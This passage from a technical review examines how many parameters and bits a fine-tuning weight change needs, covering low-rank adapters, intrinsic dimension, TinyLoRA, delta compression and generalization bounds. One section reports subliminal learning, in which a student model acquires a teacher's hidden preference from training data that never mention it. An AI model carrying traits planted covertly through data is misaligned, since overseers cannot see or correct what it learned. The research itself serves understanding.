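Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) used a gentler test in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. Every ten training steps, they replaced the accumulated weight change with its strongest piece, then continued training, which gave the model a chance to adapt. On arithmetic puzzles, models trained this way received clearly lower training rewards than those trained with the standard method, but did only slightly worse on the test set.

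The researchers found that the many weaker directions together held almost all of the squared norm, and they argue that these directions preserve other abilities. When they kept only the strongest direction of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's update and enlarged it, the model's instruction-following score fell from 53.4 to 46.7 percent and its safety score from 86.6 to 82.2. Most of the other models trained purely by reinforcement learning also lost a few points. But the enlargement itself may have caused these drops, so a better comparison would remove the weaker directions and leave the strongest one at its original size.

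Ye and colleagues also infer that the weak directions are not random noise, because their singular values drop quickly at first and then decline almost linearly. The singular values of a large square matrix of independent random numbers do the same, so the shape of the curve cannot distinguish the weak directions from random noise.

### Intruder dimensions

Two changes with the same rank can also relate differently to what the model already had. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore looked at the whole fine-tuned matrix instead of ΔW, using this test:

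1. Decompose the matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compare each of them with every output direction of the original matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.
4. If even the best match is below a chosen threshold, count the direction as an intruder dimension.

A vector can be at a wide angle to every direction in a full perpendicular set. In 4,096 dimensions, its largest absolute cosine similarity with any of them can be as low as 1/64.

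LoRA models often had intruder dimensions among their ten strongest directions, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. In Llama-2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, they appeared consistently up to rank 16. A low-rank adapter's whole effect is confined to a few directions, and if one of these becomes strong enough, it will be among the strongest in the matrix.

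Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, models with more intruder dimensions forgot more of their pre-training (a rank correlation of 0.97), but the number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, reducing it to 0.3 of its strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent.

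They also computed the entropy-based effective rank and found that it was not enough to explain the behavioral differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because any rank computed from the singular values of ΔW does not depend on its directions. Rotating ΔW to point along or away from the model's existing structure would not change any of the five quantities in the earlier table.

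### Imposed rank and needed rank

The developer chooses a LoRA adapter's rank, which sets the maximum rank of the weight change, but training may not reach it. RoBERTa-base has matrices of width 768, so a rank-768 adapter imposes no limit. With one common setting for the adapter's scale, the effective rank of its update still stayed below 100, whereas full fine-tuning gave more than 400.

The rank that a behavior needs is the lowest rank limit under which training can still produce it. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Shuttleworth and colleagues got 86.8 percent accuracy with rank-1 adapters and 87.5 percent with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning used an effective rank above 400, but the task needed hardly more than rank 1 in each matrix. A rank-1 adapter for every matrix still adds many directions across a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has seven large matrices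 in each of 32 layers, it would add 224.

Some tasks seem to need a higher rank. When Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming questions and answers, it solved 35.8 percent of test problems with rank 16, 41.7 percent with rank 64 and 49.8 percent with rank 256, which matched full fine-tuning. After continued pre-training on code, rank 256 reached only 22.4 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for full fine-tuning. But the training settings may explain part of these gaps, since even the rank-256 results depended heavily on the adapter's scaling factor.

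A higher limit on rank can even weaken a behavior. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model prompted to love cats, for example, writes only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers may then name cats as its favorite animal, although the data never mention cats. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at different adapter ranks and recorded how often the student's answers contained the teacher's favorite animal.

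| Animal | Before training | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 15.4% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 10.3% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

The preference rose with rank, peaked at a different rank for each animal and then declined. It also disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suggest that at intermediate ranks the student matches the teacher's numbers by acquiring the teacher's preference. With more trainable parameters, it may be able to fit the numbers without acquiring the preference, since training rewards only matching the numbers. In adapters of rank below 64, the first singular direction alone reproduced most of the effect, even though the singular values did not drop sharply after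 the first.

Rank may not be the only cause of the decline. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate for all ranks, and they did not scale the adapters down as the rank grew, so a higher-rank adapter could move the model further at each step. The peak also depends on both the animal and the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. When the system prompt introduced the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate at which the student named wolf peaked at rank 8 instead of rank 32, reaching 97.9 percent.

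## How few trainable numbers are enough to learn the behavior?

Lowering an adapter's rank reduces the number of trained parameters only up to a point, because even at rank 1 each matrix needs its own column and row. Measurements of intrinsic dimension can use far fewer trained parameters. The experimenter fixes a few patterns of change in advance, each spread over many weights, and trains only how much of each pattern to add.

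### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method for networks trained from scratch. For a network with D weights, they write

θ = θ0 + Pz,

where θ0 holds the starting weights, z is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a table of random numbers with D rows and d columns. P stays fixed throughout. Each of its columns is one pattern of change, and the matching entry of z sets how much of that pattern to add. Because z starts at zero, the network begins at θ0, and training can reach only a d-dimensional slice of the weight space, called a subspace. The experimenter raises d and retrains until the network reaches 90 percent of the performance of ordinary training, and takes that d as the intrinsic dimension.

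A toy problem with 1,000 weights illustrates intrinsic dimension. The first hundred weights must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10, which gives ten equations. With ten trainable numbers there are also ten unknowns, so a random subspace nearly always contains a solution, but with nine it almost never does. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, although the problem has 1,000 weights.

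Li and colleagues chose 90 percent because matching ordinary training exactly gave unstable results. Tiny differences in accuracy could push the required dimension close to D or make it drop sharply. They measured these values:

| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
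| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Digits with pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| The video game Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Digits with labels shuffled | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

With shuffled labels there is no rule to learn, so the network has to memorize 50,000 arbitrary answers, and the dimension rises about 250-fold. The shuffled-pixel results show that the dimension also depends on how well the network suits the task. A convolutional network is built to use patterns among neighboring pixels, and it needs almost five times as many dimensions when the pixels are rearranged by one fixed shuffle. A fully connected network isn't built around pixel positions, and it needs 750 dimensions with or without the shuffle.

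### From small classifiers to language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to fine-tuning, with the pre-trained weights as θ0. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, a table P with 1,000 columns would take up 1.42 terabytes, so they used the Fastfood transform instead of storing P. This transform applies a fixed sequence of random sign flips, shuffles, random rescalings and a standard transform that mixes all the entries, which a computer can do quickly.

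They also tried a layer-aware version, in which the weights of layer i are

θ_i = θ0,i + λ_i P(z)_i.

The extra number λ_i lets training concentrate the change in the layers where it helps most. Each λ counts toward the total, so a model with m layers has m fewer numbers left for z. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, adding the λs lowered RoBERTa-Large's dimension from 322 to 207. On QQP, a similar test for pairs of questions with about a hundred times as many training examples, the dimension was 774 with or without them. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP.

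These figures were remarkable in 2020, but they understate how many trainable numbers are needed to learn the behavior, because the 90 percent rule applies to the final score rather than the improvement from fine-tuning. On MRPC, a model that always gives the same answer is right about 68 percent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-base is right about 89 percent. The threshold is therefore about 80 percent, which requires only a little more than half of the improvement.

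### Why a random subspace can contain a solution

In three dimensions, a random line nearly always meets a given plane but misses a given line. More generally, in a space of D dimensions, a random flat subspace of dimension d nearly always meets a flat set of solutions of dimension s if d + s is at least D. In the toy problem, the solutions form a flat set of 990 dimensions, so a random subspace of ten dimensions is enough to reach one.

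The good weights of a real network do not form a flat set. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, therefore used a result from high-dimensional geometry, Gordon's escape theorem. Picture a sphere around the starting weights, and project onto it every set of weights whose loss (the error that training minimizes) is low enough. Let w be the Gaussian width of this image, which measures how far it extends on average in random directions. The threshold is then

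d* = D − w².

Well below d*, a random subspace almost certainly misses the good weights. Above d*, the theorem's counterpart guarantees that the subspace hits them only if their image has a suitably convex shape, so for real networks the formula is more an explanation than a prediction. Larsen and colleagues did find that small image classifiers jumped sharply from failure to success as d grew.

For a bowl-shaped loss, their approximation puts the threshold at no more than roughly

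Σ R² / (R² + r_i²),

where R is the distance from the start to the bottom of the bowl and r_i is how far the weights can stray from the bottom in direction i before the loss is too high. A direction with a tolerance of ten times R adds about 0.01 to the sum, and one with a tolerance of a tenth of R adds about 0.99. The sum therefore roughly counts the directions that training has to get right. If most directions hardly matter, it can be tiny even in a space of billions of dimensions.

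Every term in the formula shrinks as R does, which also explains why the base model matters so much. Larsen and colleagues tested this by training all the weights for a few steps before restricting training to a random subspace. This lowered the threshold for the higher accuracies. Pre-training may do the same for fine-tuning on a much larger scale, by starting the network close to a wide region of good weights.

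### Choosing the subspace from a finished run

Most directions in a random subspace do nothing for the task. Larsen and colleagues also trained their classifiers normally, found the main directions in which the weights had moved, and then trained again from the start, changing the weights only along those directions. Between 20 and 60 directions were enough for full accuracy.

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, did much the same with language models. They saved the weights after every epoch of a normal fine-tuning run, extracted the main directions of movement for each layer, and trained again with 32 numbers per layer (64 for the largest dataset). Averaged over eight language tasks, RoBERTa-base scored 84.4 in these subspaces, compared with 85.4 for full fine-tuning and 71.1 in random subspaces of the same size. But they also trained the embedding layer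 (which turns tokens into lists of numbers) and the final classifier in full, so the total number of trained parameters was much higher. Training only the embedding layer and classifier gave a score of 57.0.

Choosing the subspace this way has a more basic problem. Suppose the single column of P is Δ, the weight change from a finished run. Then θ0 + zΔ is the fully trained model when z = 1, and the intrinsic dimension is 1 for any behavior. The information about the behavior is now in P instead of z. A low dimension is informative about the behavior only if the choice of P did not depend on that behavior, or if one also counts the information used to choose P.

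Some of the advantage of trained subspaces carries over between tasks. When Zhang and colleagues left out one of eight tasks and built a seven-dimensional subspace from the other seven, RoBERTa-base averaged 75.6 on the left-out task, compared with 60.0 in a random eight-dimensional subspace. So the directions useful for fine-tuning depend partly on the model, not only on the behavior being learned.

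### TinyLoRA

Morris and colleagues took the subspace from the base model itself. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, changes a matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(Σ_i v_i P_i)Vᵀ.

It works as follows:

1. Decompose W by SVD and keep only its r strongest pieces. Their input directions form V, their output directions form U, and their singular values form the first Σ. Morris and colleagues used r = 2.
2. Draw u random matrices P_1 to P_u, each with r rows and r columns, and freeze them.
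3. Train only the numbers v_1 to v_u. The sum in brackets is a two-by-two matrix that determines how strongly each of the two input directions now drives each of the two output directions.
4. Let several matrices share the same v.

With n layers, m matrices per layer, u trainable numbers in each v, and n_tie matrices sharing each v, the total number of trainable numbers is nmu/n_tie. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 such matrices, so setting u = 1 without sharing gives 196 trainable numbers. Reducing that to 13 requires about 15 matrices to share each number. If every matrix shares one v and u = 1, a single number adjusts the whole network.

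Since the change is proportional to v, TinyLoRA is a case of θ0 + Pz in which the base model's strongest directions partly determine P. According to Zhu and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning tends to avoid those directions. Both results can hold, because changes other than those that unrestricted training tends to make may also work.

On GSM8K, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91 percent with 13 trained numbers and 95 percent with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83 and 84 percent at the same sizes. Morris and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the group's average. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and kept the best.

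How impressive the 91 percent is depends on the model's starting score, and their paper gives two different ones. One comes from the comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. The other comes from a set-up with harder mathematics problems, for which the paper takes the scores of the untrained and fully trained models from earlier work.

| | GSM8K training | Harder mathematics training |
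|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76% | 88.2% |
| After training 13 numbers | 91% | 91.8% |
| Gain | 15 points | 3.6 points |
| Full fine-tuning | about 96% | 91.7% |

The 96 percent score follows from the paper's statement that 120 numbers recovered 95 percent of the improvement; the paper does not report it directly. Thirteen numbers therefore provide about three quarters of the available gain in the first set-up and all of it in the second, where there was hardly anything to gain. The starting score matters even more for supervised fine-tuning, where a final score of 83 percent is a gain of 7 points from 76 percent but a loss of about 5 points from 88.2 percent. The 76 percent starting score may reflect a prompt or scoring method that suited the untrained model badly. It could also be a mistake, because the paper gives the same score for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model.

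The average over six mathematics tests, five of them harder than GSM8K, gives a better idea of how much a model can improve when only a few numbers are trained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.3 percent before training, 50.1 percent after training 13 numbers, 53.2 percent after training 196, and 55.2 percent after full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87 percent of it.

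### Random parameters and well-chosen ones

One can also train a few individual parameters instead of patterns and freeze the rest. Donoway and coauthors did this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They measured how much of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned model this closed, so that what the base model could already do didn't count. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, fitted the results across several task formats and model families.

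Some random choices of parameters work better than others. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, point out that the results above for randomly chosen parameters came from a search over random seeds and training settings. To study the choice of parameters, they froze A in a LoRA adapter BA and trained only some of the entries of B, chosen either at random or by a short test. The test measured the gradient of each entry on about 50 examples and picked the entries with the largest average gradient, which favors entries that the examples consistently push in the same direction.

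| Training | Before | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 50,000 entries, average of seven tests | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 entries, GSM8K | 62.1% | 62.3% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B, 1,000 entries, MATH-500 | 50.6% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 62.6% |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. Under supervised fine-tuning, it hardly mattered which entries were trained, while under reinforcement learning, training random entries achieved almost nothing. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to the gradients. In supervised fine-tuning, successive gradients point in similar directions, so nearly any entry accumulates a useful change. In reinforcement learning, successive gradients are almost unrelated, so the steps cancel out for most entries.

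Training 13 TinyLoRA numbers can work even when training 10,000 random entries of B does not. Each TinyLoRA number adjusts the strongest directions of many matrices, whereas an entry of B affects one output coordinate of one matrix. The models also differ. Morris and colleagues mainly used models that already followed instructions, and in one of Sehanobish and Lovering's tests on such a model (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500), random entries did almost as well as chosen ones.

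### Searching without gradients

With only a few trainable numbers, gradients are no longer necessary. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tuned TinyLoRA adapters by Bayesian optimization. The method tries a setting of the numbers, scores the resulting model on a batch of problems, fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, and uses it to pick the next setting. They compared this with GRPO in the same random subspaces. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points were:

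| Trainable numbers | Bayesian optimization | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| 256 | not robust at this size | 16.9 |
| 81 million (LoRA) | not applicable | 28.5 |

With two trainable numbers, GRPO missed settings that gave three times the gain it achieved. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that d numbers are too few, because the optimizer, the learning rate or the particular subspace may have caused the failure. Like other minimal footprints, every estimate of intrinsic dimension is thus only an upper bound.

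The same experiments show that the headline results depend heavily on one model family. Training up to four numbers with GRPO added at most 1.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had little room to improve in this set-up, and even a full LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points on MATH-500. In the figures Morris and colleagues use, full fine-tuning added 13.6 points to the same model on that test. This difference suggests that a good part of the measured gain depends on how the experimenters prompt and score the untrained model.

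### What the number depends on besides the behavior

An intrinsic dimension means little without the conditions of the measurement:

- **The family of subspaces.** The required number can be in the hundreds for random patterns, a few dozen for patterns from a training run, and 1 if the pattern is the finished weight change.
- **The threshold.** By the 90 percent rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have an intrinsic dimension of zero on GSM8K if it starts at 88.2 percent, because 90 percent of the fully trained score is only 82.5.
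- **The optimizer and learning rate.** Besides the failures of GRPO in small subspaces, Li and colleagues note that Adam takes a different path when one rotates the coordinates of the subspace, whereas plain gradient descent does not.
- **The training signal.** Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does for the same performance. They suggest that the model uses up capacity on details of the example answers that are irrelevant to the task.
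- **The size of the base model.** Larger pre-trained models need fewer trained numbers.

Larger models tend to need fewer trainable numbers, but only after pre-training. When Li and colleagues trained 20 networks of different sizes from scratch on handwritten digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Aghajanyan and colleagues compared a range of pre-trained language models and found that the dimension tended to fall as the number of weights rose. Morris and colleagues saw the same trend within the Qwen2.5 family. On their six mathematics tests, 16 numbers gave the 3-billion-parameter model 29 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 13 numbers gave the 7-billion-parameter model 66 percent. The number of matrices available to change does not explain this difference, because the larger model has fewer of them (196, compared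 with 252).

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast between model sizes. Supervised fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, substantially improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The 32-billion model also improved substantially with a rank-1 adapter, so its gains were not only a result of having more parameters to train.

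### Does the training only unlock what was there?

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K, and that training only has to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning mainly changes the model's choices at a few uncertain points in its answers, using reasoning patterns that the base model already has. In four pairs of base and trained models, an adapter with less than half a percent of the model's parameters reproduced the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning.

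A low intrinsic dimension does not by itself show that a model already had the skill before training. The pole-balancing network in Li and colleagues' experiments started from random weights, with no existing skill, and needed only four trainable numbers because the task was easy. That explanation fails for mathematics word problems, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues could achieve little on GSM8K with random weights. If 13 numbers are enough with the pre-trained weights, those weights must supply nearly everything else. The benefit of larger pre-trained models also supports this conclusion.

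However, much of the gain from this training may not come from better reasoning. Sehanobish and Lovering report that training 10,000 chosen entries raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 9.5 to 64.2 percent on GSM8K, but elsewhere they give the same base model's score as 44.5 percent. If the higher baseline is right, most of the 55-point gain came from something like answering in the expected form, and only about 20 points came from solving more problems. The smallest adapters also achieve only part of the improvement. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO training of 256 numbers achieved about 60 percent of LoRA's improvement, and it isn't clear whether the rest is new learning or just harder to reach through so few patterns.

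Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies TinyLoRA to how high a robot holds an object while carrying it, but this too adjusts something the robot can already do. Using the same adapters to teach facts that the base model cannot know would be a harder test of the unlocking explanation. The results with shuffled digit labels suggest that the number of trainable parameters needed would then grow with the amount of material. Donoway and colleagues also expect the number of bits each parameter absorbs to level off earlier for elicitation than for teaching.

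## How many bits does it take to write the weight change down?

Description length is the number of bits that a sender with the fine-tuned model must transmit so that a receiver with only the base model can rebuild a model with the behavior. Unlike a count of trainable numbers, it can include how precisely each number has to be written and what else the receiver needs to know to use the numbers.

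The sender and receiver have to agree on a code first. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe the standard arrangement, a two-part code. Both parties know a list of inputs X, but only the sender knows the correct labels Y. The sender transmits a model h, then the labels in a code that spends fewer bits on labels to which h gives a high probability. The total is

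−log2 α(h) − log2 p(Y | X; h),

where α(h) is the probability the two parties assigned to h in advance. A model with α(h) = 1/1,024 therefore costs 10 bits. The description length of an edit is the first part of this sum, with the edit in place of the model.

No code can give every edit a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Kraft condition, which requires the lengths ℓ of all possible descriptions to satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1, so at most 2^k edits can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. The parties also have to fix the code before training. Otherwise they could give the finished edit a one-bit name, much as a subspace built from Δ gives any behavior an intrinsic dimension of 1.

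### Why precision has to be paid for

Piantadosi in 2018 and Boué in 2019 argued that a single real number of unlimited precision can encode a whole dataset. For yes-or-no labels, a simple version writes each label as a binary digit after the point, so yes, no, yes, yes becomes 0.1011. Multiplying this number by 2^i and discarding the fraction gives an integer that is odd if label i is yes and even if it is no. This "model" fits any number of labels perfectly with one parameter, but the parameter needs one binary digit per label, so a million labels take a million digits.

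Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, make the same point about networks: a single weight could in principle hold an entire corpus, and keeping weights small doesn't prevent this. They measure the description length of each weight by writing it as a fraction and encoding its sign, numerator and denominator. In their code, 0.1 takes few bits because it is 1/10, while the smaller number 0.02234 takes more because it is 1,117/50,000. An ordinary binary code wouldn't capture this difference, since neither number has an exact binary form. A measure of description length therefore has to count the bits used for precision, but that count still depends on the code.

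### The same model in billions of bits or in 208

Real models store weights at fixed precision, so the accounting is straightforward. Suppose fine-tuning changed 20 percent of the 7,615,487,488 weights in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A map with one bit per weight, 1 for changed and 0 for unchanged, takes 7.6 billion bits. Because zeros are more common, a better code can shorten the map to

−0.2 log2 0.2 − 0.8 log2 0.8 ≈ 0.722 bits per weight,

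or about 5.5 billion bits. If the changes are scattered without any pattern, no code can do much better. This pays only for the positions, before the sender has transmitted a single new value.

| What the sender transmits | Bits | What the receiver must already have |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 121.8 billion | The architecture |
| The positions of the changed 20% | 5.5 billion | The base model |
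| The new values at those positions, uncompressed | 24.4 billion | The base model and the positions |
| A rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers | 48 million | The base model, the adapter formula, its scale and the list of adapted matrices |
| 13 TinyLoRA numbers at 16 bits each | 208 | The base model, the full TinyLoRA recipe and the random seed |

Morris and colleagues report that their smallest successful adapter takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes. A receiver can recover the weight change from those bits only by reproducing everything else exactly. That requires the same random-number generator and seed for TinyLoRA's fixed matrices, the same rule for sharing numbers between matrices, and the same decomposition software, since the signs of singular vectors are partly arbitrary.

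These extras are small compared with a list of positions but large compared with 208 bits. The Python scripts that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to adapt their models took between about 2,100 and 8,400 bits, not counting software libraries. If a sender had to transmit such a script along with the 208 bits, the script would make up most of the message.

### Exact copies

An exact copy has to reproduce every stored weight, even where the change does nothing for the behavior. Such copies compress poorly after ordinary fine-tuning. *ULPack* (2026) presents a lossless compressor and tests it on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions and stored in 32-bit numbers. With the original GPT-2 available for reference, the compressed change took 66 percent as much space as the uncompressed weights, or about 21 bits per weight. An earlier lossless method, FM-Delta, took 68 percent.

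Single steps of reinforcement learning compress far better, because most weights don't change after rounding to bfloat16. Hu, Zhao and colleagues sent only the positions and new values of the weights that changed, which made each transfer 32 to 54 times smaller than the full model. Compressing those two lists losslessly made the transfers 60 to 101 times smaller, for models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. Miahi and Belilovsky report transfers more than 100 times smaller with a similar method.

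The arithmetic agrees with these figures. If 0.61 percent of the weights change, and each change takes 32 bits for its position and 16 for its value, the transfer shrinks about 55-fold. With an ideal code for the positions, it shrinks about 106-fold. But these savings are for a single update, and for a whole run that changes 20 percent of the weights, the positions and uncompressed values above take 29.9 billion bits, a quarter of the full model.

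### Copies that behave as well

The receiver usually needs the behavior rather than the exact weights, so the sender can choose any edit that scores well enough. The description length then depends on the score required.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, a simple way to make a weight change take fewer bits to store. DARE sets a random share p of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, one change in ten survives, at ten times its size. The rescaling keeps the expected value of each layer output the same, and the random errors largely cancel because each output sums thousands of small contributions. In models after supervised fine-tuning, DARE could drop 90 percent of the changes, and 99 percent in the largest, with little loss in performance. It failed after continued pre-training, where changes reached about 0.03,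 compared with at most 0.002 after supervised fine-tuning.

DARE drops weight changes at random, so if the sender and receiver share the random seed, the receiver can regenerate the positions of the dropped changes from almost no extra bits. With 16 bits for each remaining value, dropping 90 percent of the changes leaves an average of 1.6 bits per weight, and dropping 99 percent leaves 0.16.

*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reduces every weight change to its sign and multiplies the signs in each matrix by a single scale. The scale starts as the average absolute change, which minimizes the squared error, so changes of 3, −1, 2 and −2 become 2, −2, 2 and −2. A short training run then adjusts only the scales to make the outputs match those of the fine-tuned model. Storing the edit this way takes about one bit per weight instead of the usual 16.

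BitDelta lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's GSM8K score from 22.7 to 20.2 percent and its score for truthful answers from 45.3 to 45.0. The base model already scored 13.6 and 39.0, so BitDelta kept about 73 percent of the gain on the first test and 94 percent on the second. Liu, Xiao and colleagues also tried keeping the 128 strongest singular directions of each change. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, storing those directions at 16 bits takes exactly one bit per weight, the same as BitDelta. At this equal size, BitDelta had a clear advantage on GSM8K only after its scales were adjusted. The initial versions scored 18.3 percent for BitDelta and 17.8 for the low-rank copy, while the final versions scored 20.2 and 11.8.

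The largest savings of 2025 came from combining both ideas. *UltraDelta*, the method in *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025), rounds each change to one of 16 values, which takes four bits, and then drops most of the changes at random. It drops fewer in layers where the changes vary more. On 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 family, it dropped 95 percent of the changes for a reported 80-fold saving. The average score on mathematics, coding and truthfulness was 45.6, compared with 45.4 for the uncompressed models. On 13-billion-parameter models, it dropped 97 percent for a 133-fold saving, and the average score rose from 50.9 to 52.1.

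Those ratios count only the bits for the surviving values. For example, 16 bits divided by 5 percent of four bits is 80. This is fair if the receiver can regenerate the random positions from a seed. If the sender had to list them, the positions would take more bits than the values, and the ratios would fall to about 33 and 51. Even with 80-fold compression, the weight change for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 billion bits.

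The weight changes in newer models are harder to compress. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average weight change grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and existing compression methods did worse as it grew. Scaling up every change scales up the compression error by the same factor, so the same relative error disturbs the network more.

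Their method first stores the signs of the weight change, as BitDelta does, and then adds a low-rank approximation of the remaining error. They compared it with BitDelta, plain low-rank compression, and Delta-CoMe, which stores the singular directions at different precisions. The table gives results for five heavily fine-tuned models, including GSM8K scores for one. That model scored 88.9 percent uncompressed, and its base model scored 5.5 percent.

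| Method | Bits per weight | GSM8K score of one model | Average loss across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitDelta | 1 | 39.2% | 56.1% |
| Low-rank copy | 2 | 69.8% | 35.6% |
| Delta-CoMe | 2 | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| D-QRELO | 2 | 84.8% | 6.2% |

The comparison doesn't include UltraDelta, so it is unclear whether 80-fold savings are possible for models trained this heavily. Training on more examples also doesn't necessarily put more of the behavior into the weights. The extra examples may only have moved the weights further.

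Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that even one bit per weight greatly overstates what fine-tuning adds. Their smallest model has 3 billion parameters, so one bit per weight would come to 3 billion bits, while the whole GSM8K training set takes only about 30 million. Sending the examples and letting the receiver repeat the training would take about a hundredth as many bits.

### How a short description becomes a guarantee

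Another way to get a short description is to train for a weight change that has one. This saves space and also limits how closely the change can fit chance patterns in the training data.

Suppose an edit makes the model fail on a share ε of all problems. The chance that it still solves n randomly drawn training problems is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most 2^k edits with descriptions of k bits or fewer, so the chance that any edit this bad passes is at most 2^k e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

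ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Yang and colleagues give this bound for rules that fit all their training examples. For example, if a model with a 208-bit edit solved all 7,500 GSM8K training problems, we could be 95 percent confident that it would fail on at most about 2 percent of new problems drawn the same way.

Real models also fail on some training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published in July, therefore use a bound that allows for errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on new problems is no lower than the training accuracy minus

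(1 + 1/√n) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where C is the description length in bits, m is the number of training problems and n is the number of answers sampled for each. A language model also picks its tokens at random. To deal with this, they treat the random numbers as part of the input, drawn independently of the edit, so that each problem and set of random numbers leads to one fixed answer.

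The guarantee is useful only if C is small compared with m. Zhu, Alur and Kang got there in these steps, with Qwen3.5-4B as the base model:

1. Train a rank-64 LoRA "teacher" by reinforcement learning.
2. Train a TinyLoRA "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers the student writes. The student has 16 numbers in each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total.
3. Round every number to one of five values.
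4. Compress the resulting list, and add 80 bits for the five values and 4 bits for having chosen five levels out of ten options.

Choices fixed before training, including the random seed and the placement of the adapters, add no bits, but the sender has to encode choices made afterwards, as the last 4 bits illustrate. The teacher adds no bits because the bound depends on the final edit and not on how anyone found it.

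| Training domain | Description length (bits) | Training problems | Points subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
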